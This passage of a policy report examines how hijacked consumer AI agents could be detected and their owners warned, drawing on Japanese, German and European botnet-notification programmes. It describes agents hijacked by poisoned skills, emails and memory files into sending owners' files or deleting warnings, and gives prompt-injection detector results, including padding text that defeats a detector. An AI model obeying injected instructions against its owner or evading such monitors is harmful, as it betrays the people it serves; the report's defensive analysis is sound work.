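An ISP can see which servers a customer's agent connects to, when, and how much data passes. Encryption hides the rest, and a connection to a model company looks much the same whether the agent is summarising the news or forwarding the owner's mail. The ISP has a realistic chance of detecting a hijack only when it involves a server that defenders already know. Some malicious skills download password-stealing software from such a server, and the worm that Zhang and colleagues built could fetch new instructions from a web address. In these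 cases a sinkhole would work just as it does against a botnet, but it would not catch an attacker who tells the agent to send stolen files through the owner's Gmail account.

Hosting firms matter far more for agents than they did for Mirai. Çetin and colleagues found over 87% of Mirai-infected addresses in home broadband networks and 0.2% at hosting companies, whereas three cloud companies hosted about half of the exposed OpenClaw agents in March 2026. A hosting firm can watch the traffic leaving a rented server and could technically examine its disk. Traffic alone will often not show whether an agent has been hijacked, as with the servers that DataDome caught copying prices.

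The model company receives the most useful data. A model can act only on the text it is given, so an agent normally sends the model the user's request, the standing instructions, the descriptions of the agent's skills, and whatever the agent has just read. The company therefore receives any altered instruction file or poisoned email in readable form. It still has to recognise the text as malicious, and it learns little about what the agent does not send, such as separate malware on the same computer. Use of a stolen API key looks like the owner's own use unless the volume or location changes. If the owner runs a local model, the company receives nothing.

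The marketplace can inspect a skill once for everyone who might install it, and may have records of who downloaded it. But an inspection covers only what the skill contained at the time. GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, describes an OpenClaw bug that let an add-on load code from outside the part the security scan had checked. An attacker needed trusted access to exploit the bug, and the developers have since fixed it.

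Websites see only an agent's requests, and a BSI spokesperson said that even telling agents from people is getting harder, according to osna.fm. The FBI's warning lists some signs of an AI-driven attack, such as decisions made faster than a person could make them, quick changes to requests that fail, and immediate use of newly found passwords. These signs don't show whether the AI program's owner or a stranger is directing it. Attackers also disguise the label that a program gives a website, sometimes adding words such as "authorized". A company that holds one of the agent's accounts is in a better position to spot a hijacking because it knows how that account is normally used. That is how Google came to suspend the mail account of Irarrázaval's agent.

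The AI company behind a provider-run agent both supplies the model and hosts the agent, so it can compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. It is still hard to tell which of those actions an attacker caused.

### How well detectors work

Two studies from October 2026 tested software meant to make this decision. Liu's detectors screen text before an agent reads it, while Abbasi and colleagues' detectors assess a finished session from the record of the agent's actions.

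In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the results that tools return to an agent, such as emails, calendar entries and payment confirmations. At their normal settings, the detectors' false-alarm rates on harmless results ranged from zero to over 90%. One widely used detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the harmless results in the AgentDojo benchmark, which would have interrupted 69% of the tasks. Another classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence.

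Liu then adjusted each detector until it flagged 1% of harmless results, and measured how many attacks it caught. The best, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% in AgentDojo and all of them in a second benchmark that simulates customer service. Others did well on one benchmark and badly on another. PIGuard, for example, caught 95% of attacks in a set of emails, tables and code answers, but 2% in AgentDojo. Liu traced the difference to PIGuard's training data, which included more than a thousand examples from the set where it did well. Liu notes that even the good results are upper limits, because the attacks were fixed texts and a real attacker could rewrite them until the detector missed them.

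In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) asked what fraction of alarms would be correct if hijacks were rare. The answer depends on three numbers: the share of sessions that are hijacked (*h*), the share of hijacked sessions that the detector catches (*c*), and the share of clean sessions that it wrongly flags (*f*).

share of alarms that are correct = *h* × *c* / (*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

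One detector looked at which tools the agent called and at simple features such as the length of the results. It caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of clean ones. In a test set where half the sessions are hijacked, about 80% of its alarms are correct. If only 2% are hijacked, under 8% of its alarms are correct, and an analyst must review about twelve false alarms for each hijack caught.

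Several findings suggest that hijacked consumer agents would be even harder to detect. Hiding the names of the tools from this detector, as if every tool were new to it, raised its false-alarm rate from 19% to 66%, and owners of consumer agents often add new skills. None of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on the other. Adding 1,200 characters to the text containing the injected instruction cut the share of hijacks caught from 77% to 3%, although the researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agent.

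A different approach did carry over from one benchmark to the other. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses an AI model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of hijacked sessions in AgentDojo and flagged 4% of clean ones, but on the other benchmark it flagged 31% of clean ones. At a 2% attack rate, about a third of its alarms would be correct with the lower false-alarm rate and about a twentieth with the higher. Checking whether an action fits the request seems the more promising method, but its error rate evidently depends on what people use their agents for, and neither benchmark consists of real consumers' sessions.

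### False alarms among ten million users

At national scale, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can flag more clean agents than hijacked ones. Suppose ten million people in a country each use one AI agent, and attackers have hijacked 100,000 of the agents. A detector checks every agent once, catches 80% of the hijacked ones and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It raises 80,000 correct alarms and 99,000 false ones, so more than half of the people warned have nothing to fix. If attackers have hijacked only 10,000 agents, the detector raises 8,000 correct alarms and still almost 100,000 false ones.

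Liu's 1% false alarm rate is for each text an agent reads, so the chance of a false alarm over a whole task or day is higher. A detector called Wolf Defender wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless results in AgentDojo but 3.1% of the tasks, because a task involves several results. An agent that reads twenty emails and web pages a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would have at least one on about 18% of days. Across ten million users, about 1.8 million people would be wrongly flagged every day.

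If 100,000 agents were hijacked, a detector could flag at most about one clean agent in 1,100 for nine in ten of its alarms to be correct. Existing tests are too small to show that any detector meets this standard. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a detector that sets traps for hijacked agents, tested for false alarms by running 97 harmless tasks five times each. Even if none of those 485 runs had set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still have been 0.8%, nearly nine times the limit.

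Requiring a second, different signal before warning anyone would greatly reduce false alarms. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 64,000 correct alarms and only 990 false ones would remain. The mistakes would probably be related, though, because an unusual but legitimate task may well confuse both detectors.

Another option is to search for the text of known attacks. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions that Abbasi and colleagues examined and in none of the clean ones. A model company with the text of a spreading attack could search incoming requests for it and raise hardly any false alarms. Like a sinkhole, this method is accurate for one known attack and useless against others. The phrases also appeared in 95% of the sessions in which the agent resisted the attack, so a match shows only that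 an agent received the instruction, not that it obeyed. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' worm experiment reworded the instructions when they passed them on in messages, which would defeat a search for exact text.

### Reports to owners so far

A channel for reporting exposed agents already exists. According to Shadowserver's *Network Reporting*, the foundation publishes 145 types of report, and national response teams can pass the data on to the networks in their country. In November 2026 Shadowserver began using this channel to report exposed copies of 15 programs that use AI agents to break into computer systems. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes the daily scans, which found around 4,200 exposed copies on November 23. The public can see only totals by country, but network operators can get the individual addresses for free.

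These are hacking tools, but some belong to security teams that use them legitimately, and an exposed copy isn't necessarily attacking anyone. Over two weeks in November, Shadowserver's honeypots recorded traffic from just over 80 addresses running such tools.

For consumer agents, national teams have so far mostly published advice. Belgium's cybersecurity centre warned about critical flaws in OpenClaw, Techzine reported. Germany's CERT-Bund listed 67 flaws, most rated "high" and some "critical", according to heise online's *Over 60 security vulnerabilities in AI assistant OpenClaw resolved*. Such advice reaches people who follow security news, but it doesn't tell owners that their own agent is exposed. There appears to be no public account of Shadowserver or a national team notifying owners of exposed consumer agents, and so no evidence of how many would respond. Shadowserver could probably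 add OpenClaw to its daily scans easily, but the notices would go mainly to hosting firms.

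## Japan's NOTICE programme of warnings through internet providers

Since February 2019, Japan has had a programme to warn owners of exposed routers, cameras and other Internet of Things (IoT) devices, meaning everyday devices with an internet connection. It is called NOTICE, short for National Operation Towards IoT Clean Environment. NICT, a government research institute for communications technology, searches Japanese networks for devices with weak passwords, and internet providers warn the customers who own them. The Mirai attack of October 2016 was one of the reasons for setting up the programme. No national service gives similar warnings about exposed AI agents.

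### From scan to warning

Eto and Kasama (2025), in *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years*, describe the search, which covers only the addresses of ISPs that have joined. A fast scanner contacts each address to see whether anything answers. Another program sends a fuller request to the addresses that answered, about 1% of the total, and uses the reply to identify the device and check whether it asks for a username and password. If it does, NICT's software tries about 600 easily guessed pairs, which a 2018 change in the law allows. When a pair works, NICT sends the ISP the address and the time of the login.

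The scans find few devices that NICT can log in to. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Implementation Status of Alerting Users of Vulnerable IoT Devices* (2020), NICT scanned about 110 million addresses belonging to 50 ISPs in the programme's first year. Around 100,000 of them had a prompt for a username and password, and NICT logged in to 2,249.

ISPs receive the results through ICT-ISAC, an industry body in which Japanese telecoms companies share security information. ICT-ISAC (2023) described a monthly cycle in a presentation on its part in the project. ISPs submit their address ranges at the start of the month and get the results in the fourth week. Each ISP then looks up which customer had the address at the recorded time and writes to that customer in its own name.

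Some customers never receive a warning. Kasama, Fujita and Inoue (2025) surveyed 27 Japanese ISPs and 328 users for *Exploring Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives Towards Securing IoT Devices*. ISPs reported that they had sometimes already deleted the record of who was using the address. According to ICT-ISAC, some ISPs also skip certain customers to avoid complaints. Customers of small ISPs that resell a larger company's network can also miss out, because ICT-ISAC cannot pass on results for a reseller that has not joined.

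The model warning email names the maker, type and model of the device, links to instructions, and gives an enquiry number and a free telephone line. It states that nobody from the ISP or the support centre will ask for money or a password. It doesn't mention the weak password, which the ISP never learns.

### Vulnerable devices and infected ones

Since June 2019, ISPs have also sent a second kind of warning, to owners of devices that are already infected. NICT detects these infections through NICTER, its darknet of about 300,000 unused addresses, using the mark that Mirai leaves in its connection requests. ISPs get the results daily, and there were 162 a day on average in the first year.

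The monthly and daily lists have almost no devices in common. *Investigation of Abuse Risk of IoT Devices with Weak Password Settings* (Kasama and Murakami, 2025) compared them for February to May 2021. The monthly Telnet surveys produced 8,047 successful logins in total. NICTER detected Mirai traffic from the same address within a day of only one of these logins, although it was detecting about 500 infected addresses in Japan every day.

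Part of the reason is that Mirai shuts off Telnet on a device it infects, so the device no longer answers NICT. Most of the devices that NICT does find are ones that Mirai could enter but not infect. Of the 1,960 found in May 2021, 92% had a password on Mirai's built-in list, but none of those contained a program that Mirai needs to install itself. Kasama and Murakami don't think this makes the devices safe. They tested 35 of the models, and 17 would run an attacker's program after a login.

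The monthly search finds vulnerable devices but reveals very little about hijacked ones. The daily search finds hijacked devices but is becoming outdated. Eto (衛藤, 2025) told a government committee in *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* that it covered only Mirai. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) reports that by March 2026 only about 30% of the Japanese addresses probing the Telnet port behaved like Mirai, and that the rest also belonged to compromised devices. NICT itself reported that bots without Mirai's traits outnumbered Mirai infections worldwide in 2025. If the daily search still covers only Mirai, it misses about 70% of the Japanese devices in JPCERT/CC's data.

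### What the 32% fall can show

By December 2023, 82 ISPs with about 112 million addresses had joined, and NICT sent them 61,845 notices in the fiscal year that began in April 2023. The number of devices is lower, because NICT reports a router again every month that it stays vulnerable. Notices have increased since the first year partly because NICT lengthened its password list and began testing web login pages in addition to Telnet and its encrypted counterpart, SSH.

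Monthly cases for Telnet and SSH alone fell 32%, from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023. Eto and Kasama attribute the drop to the warnings. They add that owners probably fixed more devices than the drop suggests, because newly connected devices kept adding to the count.

Measuring from December 2020, the highest month in the series, makes the result look better. Earlier months are no better as a baseline, because ISPs were getting only about 300 cases a month in early 2020 and the later jump probably came mostly from the longer password list. The peak is also a little uncertain. Kasama and Murakami count 2,082 Telnet logins in February 2021, more than the supposed maximum, so the two papers evidently apply slightly different rules.

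The larger problem is that devices also leave the count for reasons unrelated to the warnings. Besides new addresses and switched-off devices, ICT-ISAC lists cancelled contracts, replaced routers and malware that has closed the port. Malware is the worst of these because a hijacked router then disappears from the figures just as a repaired one does. ICT-ISAC suspected this in November 2022, when one model fell from 125 cases to 79 in a month at an ISP that had taken no particular action.

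Ordinary replacement could account for the whole 32% fall over three years. If people replace a router every eight years on average, about one in 96 of the remaining vulnerable routers would go each month. If nobody connected another vulnerable one, the count would be down 31% after three years without any warnings. The eight years are an assumption, and some people do connect old devices. But most of the devices in the warnings were routers released in 2016 or earlier, and since April 2020 Japan has required new models either to have a different password on each unit or to prompt the owner to change it, so a new router removes the problem in most cases.

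A comparison group would show how well the warnings worked, and NOTICE seems to have had one by accident. Its scans cover addresses that large ISPs lease to resellers, including resellers that have not joined the programme, so NICT finds vulnerable devices whose owners never get a warning. If those devices disappeared from the count more slowly than the others, the difference would be a fair estimate of the warnings' effect. Neither Eto and Kasama nor ICT-ISAC reports such a comparison. Researchers in other countries have run controlled trials of warning emails.

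### How people read the email

NICT has since observed how people handle the warning. Participants went through emails with an interviewer in a room furnished like a home, with a router, a camera, a computer and a smartphone (Takashima [高嶋], 2026, *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*).

Only 5% picked out the warning as an email that caught their attention. Of the other 95%, 53% had not noticed it. Among those who had noticed it, 89% took it for spam or thought it had nothing to do with them. Even after reading it, 83% considered it suspicious or spam, and 15% did not.

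Takashima gives no sample size, and NICT does not appear to have published a full paper. But the percentages fit a group of 40 exactly (80 would also work). If there were 40, two people singled out the email, 20 never noticed it, 16 noticed and dismissed it, and two noticed it without dismissing it. The four who noticed it and didn't dismiss it make up 10%, but with a group this small the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The setting adds more doubt, since people may care less about a router that isn't theirs, or may look through an inbox more carefully with an interviewer in the room.

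Even so, the result agrees with what happens outside the laboratory. ICT-ISAC reported that ISPs sent several hundred warnings a month and that the support centre got a dozen or so calls. Customers reacted much more strongly to warnings about the Emotet malware because they had heard about it on the news. In the survey by Kasama and colleagues, 53% of users said that news about real attacks would make them take their devices' security more seriously, the most common answer.

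ISPs gave NICT four lessons from sending these warnings:

- Businesses respond quickly, but it is hard to get a notice to private customers at all.
- Customers can't act if they don't know which device the warning is about.
- Customers do not believe that the devices in their own home are vulnerable.
- An ISP cannot send a notice about a device that has no fix.

The user survey helps explain the first three. Many ISPs send warnings to the email address that came with the internet contract, and suspect customers no longer check it. About 70% of users had no particular worries about the security of their devices. Nine of the 20 people interviewed in depth judged their devices' security by the antivirus program on their computer, which does not check the router. Of 169 users who thought one of their devices might be compromised, or did not know, 125 had done nothing about it, and 56 of them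 said this was because they did not know where to start.

Some businesses also fail to act on warnings. In 2021 callers phoned 24 companies that had stayed on the list despite earlier warnings. About 30% promised to change the password, but did not follow through. Because the callers chose only such companies, this does not contradict the ISPs, but it shows who remains on the list after the quick responders have left it. ICT-ISAC also found that the person in a company who receives the warning is often not the person who looks after the device.

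The fourth lesson led JAIPA, the association of Japanese internet providers, to a different kind of message. In early 2026 it asked its members to warn all customers, through their websites, emails and social media, about old Wi-Fi routers that no longer get support. The only real remedy for those routers is to replace them.

*Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a Japanese website where people can request a scan of their own connection, and reports that over half of the users were able to fix the problem the scan found. Those who failed mostly didn't know how to follow the advice or were put off by the price of a new device. These users did better than owners warned by NOTICE, but the two groups are not comparable because most recipients of a NOTICE email had not gone looking for a problem.

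### The 2024 relaunch and the sharpest falls

The original law allowed NICT to try passwords only until March 2024. An amendment removed the deadline, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications relaunched the programme that April with a broader task, described in its *New “NOTICE” Launched to Promote Security Improvement for IoT Devices* (2024). NICT now also looks for devices whose firmware (built-in software) has known flaws. It works out the model from the device's replies and checks it against a database, without testing the flaw on the device. Reporting infected devices became one of NICT's formal duties, and the project began to work more closely with manufacturers.

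In April 2025 the scans covered 125 million addresses and found 14,667 devices with guessable passwords and 4,119 with high-risk firmware. NICTER detected at most 1,011 Mirai infections in a day that month. By December 2025, 96 ISPs and ten device makers were taking part in the project.

The steepest declines came when a company acted for all of its customers at once. Eto's presentation gives these cases:

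| Device | Action | Before | After | What NICT counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Link router built into apartment walls | The buildings' ISP blocked access from the internet | 13,939 (May 2024) | 1,295 (June 2024) | Vulnerable routers that NOTICE could reach |
| Home Wi-Fi router from a Japanese maker | The maker released new firmware and ISPs sent warnings | About 6,000 | About 2,000 | Infected routers that NICTER saw trying to spread malware |
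| Mobile router from a Japanese maker | ISPs sent warnings | 616 (June 2024) | 407 (September 2024) | Vulnerable routers that NOTICE could reach |

Takashima's later figures for the wall router are higher, but they again show a drop of about 90%, from 17,198 to 1,685. The drop is partly a measurement effect, because a filter that blocks attackers also blocks NICT's scanner, so the routers left the count with the flaw still in them. The filter makes them much safer while it stays in place, but it would not have removed malware from any router that was already infected.

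The figures for the Wi-Fi router are better evidence of cleanup, because NICT counted infected devices by the attacks they sent. But the firmware came out at the same time as the warnings, so the figures can't separate their effects. For the mobile router, Eto mentions no action besides the warnings, and the count fell by 34% in three months. That is a much faster fall than in the Telnet and SSH figures, but these routers connect equipment that companies maintain remotely, and ISPs describe such businesses as quick to respond.

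Two other cases needed no warning to the user. In March 2022 NICT found more than 4,000 identical devices at one ISP, all routers that the ISP had supplied to its customers. The maker wrote a fix, and the ISP had applied it by early May. In the second case NICT could log in to a group of devices but could not identify them, so it had nothing to put in a warning. After NICTER showed that the devices were infected, NICT traced the firm that had installed them and learned that they were flow meters. The installer dealt with them, and by March 2024 their count had fallen to zero.

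Eto also reported that declines in device numbers tend to level off after a while, and he compared the devices that remain to lingering snow. A country that extrapolates from the first few months of a campaign will therefore overestimate the eventual decline.

### Exposed agents and poisoned ones

A warning that an agent is exposed would work much like a NOTICE email. A scanner can recognise OpenClaw's control page and see, without guessing a token, whether the page asks for one. Where the page reveals the version, NICT's method for firmware would also work. The warning could name the program, and someone who installed it a few months ago is more likely to know what the warning refers to than the owner of a ten-year-old router. The owner would then need to change a setting or install an update, which is about as difficult as changing a router's password.

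If this channel were used for exposed agents, hosting firms would have to do much of the ISPs' work, since so many of those agents run on rented servers. The monthly cycle would be far too slow, given how fast the number of exposed agents grew in January 2026. The habits that Takashima recorded would still be an obstacle to the emails, and NOTICE's results don't provide a reliable estimate of how many owners would act on them.

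NOTICE has no equivalent of a warning that an agent's memory has been poisoned. Neither NICT's scans nor its darknet monitoring would detect the altered file, and the only outsider likely to notice it is the company that supplies the model.

If that company did report the agent to the owner's ISP, the email to the owner would have to explain which file to check, what does not belong there and which keys to cancel. Following the usual advice to update the program and change the password would leave the attacker's instructions in place. The ISPs' fourth lesson applies here too, because there is little point in sending the notice until someone writes a repair that an ordinary owner can carry out.

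Email is also a poor way to send such a warning. Many people give an agent access to their email, and an attacker who controls the agent could have it delete the warning before the owner sees it. Even an uncompromised agent should be wary, since an email telling it to change its own settings looks like a prompt injection. A text message to the owner would avoid both problems.

Takashima's plans for NOTICE include a health check that examines devices from inside the home network. ISPs had asked about such a check because scans from the internet miss so much. The equivalent for agents would be a program that the owner runs on the same computer and that could read the agent's instruction file, list of skills and scheduled tasks. It would find changes that no outside scan can detect, but only for owners who choose to run it.

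## Germany's advisory centre and the test of national programmes across 62 countries

Japan's programme warns people about vulnerable devices and largely leaves the repair to them. Germany also helped with the repair. From September 2010 its national Anti-Botnet Advisory Centre, better known by its web address botfrei.de ("bot-free"), offered free removal tools and telephone advice to anyone with an infected PC. A few other countries ran national programmes at the time but most did not, so researchers could compare the two groups. They found no sign that infections disappeared faster in countries with a programme.

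### How botfrei.de worked

eco, the trade association of the German internet industry, ran the centre with technical advice from the BSI and start-up funding of up to 2 million euros from the federal government. Herzig (2011), in *Starting the German Anti-Botnet Initiative*, gave the BSI's reasons for supporting it. In July 2010 Germany was the world's fourth-largest source of spam, and the government wanted the country out of the top ten for botnets. Earlier attempts had failed, partly because ISPs' call centres could not cope with the questions that warnings prompt, so the government paid for a shared one.

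ISPs ran honeypots and spam traps, which are mailboxes set up only to catch spam, and sent each other reports of infected IP addresses. The ISP whose customer had the address then warned that customer by email, by letter or through a web page, and pointed them to botfrei.de. Banks could do the same. Each warned customer had a ticket number, which contained no personal data but let the centre report back to the ISP or bank. ISPs decided for themselves whom to warn and generally did not block customers with infections.

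Customers could download DE-Cleaner from botfrei.de. The program searched a Windows PC for malware and removed it. Symantec, Kaspersky and Avira each supplied a version. The centre also provided a rescue CD for badly infected machines, and its phone staff took callers through the steps.

Many people used the advisory centre. The association announced in early December that the programme had cleaned its 100,000th PC, less than three months after opening (de Natris 2010, *eco*). The centre had counted 763,300 visitors by the end of January (Morawe and Gözenoglu 2011, *The Anti-Botnet Advisory Center*). By May 2012, ISPs and banks had warned 382,493 users, and people had downloaded and run the tools 1.39 million times (Kraft, *The German Anti-Botnet Advisory Center*). Calls and emails to the support staff came to less than 2% of the number of warned users. The average call took 11 minutes, down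 from 20 to 30 minutes in the first months.

Federal funding ended in 2013. eco kept the centre open, paying for it itself from 2015, and then handed it to the software company eyeo, according to eco's *botfrei.de Will Move Ahead with New Partner* (2018). People were still downloading more than 70,000 tools a month then. Support for a mobile version, the Botfrei EU Cleaner, ended in March 2019, according to G DATA's *Products, components, and features that are no longer supported*.

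The BSI still sends addresses from sinkholes to ISPs, which warn their customers. *German agency BSI sinkholed a botnet of 30,000 devices infected with BadBox* (Paganini, 2024) describes a December 2024 case in which devices were sold with the malware already installed. For customers who get a warning, the BSI's *Notification of a botnet infection from your provider* links to removal instructions for common botnets and advises non-experts to get professional help.

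### Activity and effect

Visits, calls and downloads measure a centre's activity. Its effect is the number of infections it removed that would otherwise have remained, which is much harder to find out. Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2015) made the same distinction between outputs and outcomes in *Statistical evaluation of the impact of the Pilot*, which assessed a European project that copied the German centre.

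The number of people who run a cleanup tool can be much larger than the number of PCs it fixes for good. In March 2012 the Avira version of Germany's tool scanned 17,804 PCs and found malware on 6,972 of them, or 39%. Anyone could run the tool, with or without a warning, and most of those who did had nothing to remove. Some of the infections would also have gone away without it, because Windows' automatic updates include a removal tool and because people replace old computers. Suppose the tool scans 1,000 PCs, 390 are infected, and 150 of those would have been clean within a year anyway. The tool then makes a lasting difference to at most 240 PCs, and to fewer if some become infected again.

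eco also wrote that Germany left the top ten within two years, as the government had wanted. This is weak evidence of an effect, because large countries have more bots and the ranking depends on which botnet one counts. The European evaluation put Germany anywhere from 9th to 21st of 60 countries for total infections in 2014–15, depending on the malware. Per broadband subscriber, Germany was already among the cleaner countries in 2011, the centre's first full year: 45th of 60 for Conficker, a computer worm, and 50th for spam, where 60th is the cleanest.

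The centre's manager, Peter Meyer, was less positive a few years later. In December 2016 police dismantled Avalanche, a network that criminals used to run several botnets, and the BSI's response team began sending ISPs the addresses of infected customers. In eco's *Avalanche Botnet Continues to Make Online Banking Unsafe* (2017), Meyer said most users were still ignoring their ISPs' warnings. Only a small fraction had removed the infection, according to eco, which gave no percentage.

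### Six years of Conficker logs

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tried to measure the effect of national programmes directly, using the Conficker worm. Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Later versions also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. The worm switched off Windows updates and antivirus programs, which made it hard to remove.

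Every day, each infected PC looked for its command server under 250 new domain names, and the attackers needed to register only one of them. Security companies and researchers worked out the names in advance and registered or blocked them. By spring 2009 the attackers had lost control of most of the botnet, and they later abandoned it.

Conficker is a good test of cleanup because it shrank almost entirely through people cleaning, updating or replacing their PCs, while the size of most botnets depends heavily on what the attackers do. The sinkholes also logged most of the infected machines in the world every day. Nearly a million were still infected after six years.

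The logs ran from February 2009 to September 2014. Asghari and colleagues selected 62 countries: the members of the OECD and the EU, plus others with many bots. They excluded India and Malaysia because the counts there were unreliable. They counted the addresses seen in an average hour to limit the miscounting caused by changing addresses. A weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than it was, because addresses there typically changed every day. They then divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers and removed sudden drops, which mostly occurred when a sinkhole was offline.

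In every country infections rose, levelled off and then declined. The researchers described the decline with a curve in which the botnet shrinks by the same proportion every week:

infected PCs *t* weeks after the peak = *H* × e^(−γ*t*)

*H* is the number at the peak and γ (gamma) is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, so the typical country lost 37% of its infections a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) = 0.37). Slow countries lost about 23% and the fastest more than 50%. At the median rate, half the infections are gone after a year and a half, and about a tenth remain after five years.

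Countries with a national programme did no better than the rest. If the programmes had no effect on the rate of decline, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 54% of the time (p = 0.54). The worm also spread about as fast in these countries as elsewhere. Several countries with a programme had low peaks, but so did similarly wealthy countries without one.

The peak varied much more than the decline, from 0.01% of subscribers to more than 1%, and two national characteristics accounted for most of the variation. The researchers first divided each country's peak by the share of computers running Windows XP or Vista, the main versions the worm could infect. They then compared the result with the country's rate of software piracy and its score on an index of technical development, which covers internet access, use and skills. Together these explained 78%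 of the variation on a logarithmic scale. A country with high piracy had 5.5 times the peak of one with low piracy and the same level of development. Low development meant a peak 2.2 times as high as high development did, at the same level of piracy. ("High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.)

A plausible reason for the link with piracy is that people with an unlicensed copy of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable it, so their PCs never receive the patch.

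These results concern the peak, which most countries reached around the end of 2010, so they could not show much about the German centre, which had opened that September. The researchers found only a weak link between how quickly a country cleaned up infections and how quickly its people stopped using XP and Vista. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than those versions of Windows did. Owners of infected PCs were evidently slower than average to upgrade, and are probably also less likely to visit an advice website.

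### Reasons to doubt the result

Conficker may have been an unfair test of the German centre. Staff at eco told the researchers that much of the German response took place before the centre opened. If so, the response may have lowered Germany's peak without affecting the later decline, but the centre would deserve no credit for the lower peak.

ISPs may also have ignored Conficker because the attackers no longer controlled it. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said that ISPs did receive the data. Asghari and colleagues reply that if the ISPs did nothing with it, the programmes had failed to make them act. That is a fair criticism of these programmes, but it doesn't show how much a programme can achieve against a botnet that worries ISPs. The infected PCs still posed a risk. About 15% of the addresses in the sinkhole logs of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole login details,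 also appeared in Conficker's logs. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the logs day by day.

The programmes worked with ISPs, and 64% to 89% of the Conficker bots in these countries in 2010 were on the networks of consumer ISPs, so the result can't be explained by infections outside ISP networks.

The small number of programmes is a more serious weakness. An OECD list from 2011 named only six countries with one: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Comparing so few countries with more than 50 others can reveal only a large difference. The study would have had a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result only if a randomly chosen country with a programme cleaned up faster than a randomly chosen country without one roughly 85% of the time. If the programmes had raised the yearly decline from 37% to 42%, the study would probably have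 missed it, so it is good evidence only against a dramatic effect.

### The European, Dutch and Finnish records

The European pilot, ACDC (Advanced Cyber Defence Centre), helped set up national centres on the German model from 2013. Van Eeten and colleagues compared the eight countries that had a centre by 2015 with 52 others, using data on four botnets and on spam. On average, the eight ranked about 30th of 60 for infections per subscriber, and their position barely changed between 2011 and 2014. Results did not visibly differ between centres that passed infection reports to ISPs, as in Germany, Spain, Italy and Croatia, and those that mainly published advice. Most of the centres were too new for a fair test, as the evaluators acknowledged, but the German one had been open for almost five years.

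Van Eeten and colleagues suspected that the centres were too small. They estimated that 1% of Germany's 29 million broadband subscribers, or 290,000, had an infected PC at any time, while the centre handled about 4,600 tickets a month. That figure is hard to reconcile with Kraft's. They report just over 250,000 tickets in 54 months, but Kraft had already counted 382,493 after 20 months, or about 19,000 a month. Even with no new infections, warning 290,000 people would take more than five years at the lower rate and about 15 months at the higher one, so it is less certain than their evaluation suggests that the centre was too small. The shortfall in warnings was clearer in Spain. Telefónica, the largest ISP, sent 82,400 warnings in about eight months, but they went to only 16,627 customers, while about 126,000 subscribers nationwide would have had an infection.

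In most countries, ISPs also had more similar infection rates than the evaluators had expected. Italian ISPs, for example, all had about ten times as many GameOver Zeus infections as an average ISP of their size. Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that ISPs take their lead from competitors and public authorities, so a centre might achieve more by winning over a few leading ISPs than by merely existing.

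The Netherlands came closer to this approach. Nine ISPs, the .nl domain registry and the national research network founded AbuseHUB, a clearing house that collects data on infected machines and sends it to the member whose network is affected. Its members have over 90% of the Dutch broadband market. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) found that members' share of Dutch infections fell from about 80% in 2010 to about 60% in 2015. If the number of infections on other Dutch networks had stayed the same, the members would have cut theirs by more than half.

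This is the best evidence that such a programme can work, but it has several weaknesses. The 2010 figure comes from an earlier study that used different data. Members chose to join and may have been more committed to cleanup from the start. Many of the remaining infections were at hosting firms, whose customers are not comparable with households. The researchers also found that Dutch infections were already falling faster than in other countries before AbuseHUB began, and they judged the evidence on the effect of its launch inconclusive.

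The same evaluation ranked the ISPs of 60 countries by infections per subscriber. These are the average ranks for 2015, where 60 is the cleanest:

| Source of data | Netherlands | Six countries with a long-standing programme | Eight with a recent one | Five with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 59 | 43 | 32 | 46 |
| Morto | 52 | 42 | 31 | 41 |
| GameOver Zeus (ordinary bots) | 57 | 32 | 37 | 40 |
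| GameOver Zeus (relay bots) | 58 | 34 | 39 | 41 |
| ZeroAccess | 52 | 40 | 28 | 44 |
| Spam | 56 | 42 | 37 | 43 |

In the evaluators' own averages, countries with no programme (Britain, the Czech Republic, Luxembourg, New Zealand and Norway) were slightly cleaner than countries with a long-standing one on five of the six sources, although the groups are too small for such differences to mean much. These averages don't support the evaluators' conclusion that countries with a long-standing programme did better on every source except GameOver Zeus. The Netherlands was far ahead of all three groups.

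Finland was even cleaner, ranking first among the 60 countries in the European evaluation on four sources and second on the fifth. Its national response team, telecoms regulator and main ISPs have worked together on warnings and cleanup since about 2005. Finnish networks had about 14 Conficker addresses a day per million subscribers, compared with between 240 and 297 in Australia, Japan, France and Germany.

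Asghari and colleagues attribute Finland's record to its long effort. Wealth and low piracy probably helped, but can hardly explain a 17- to 21-fold gap between Finland and countries as rich as Australia and Germany. However, none of these studies measured Finnish infections before 2005, so the country may already have been unusually clean. Finland differs from most countries with an advice centre in that its regulator took part and its ISPs have long run their own tools for detecting infections.

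### An advice centre for hijacked agents

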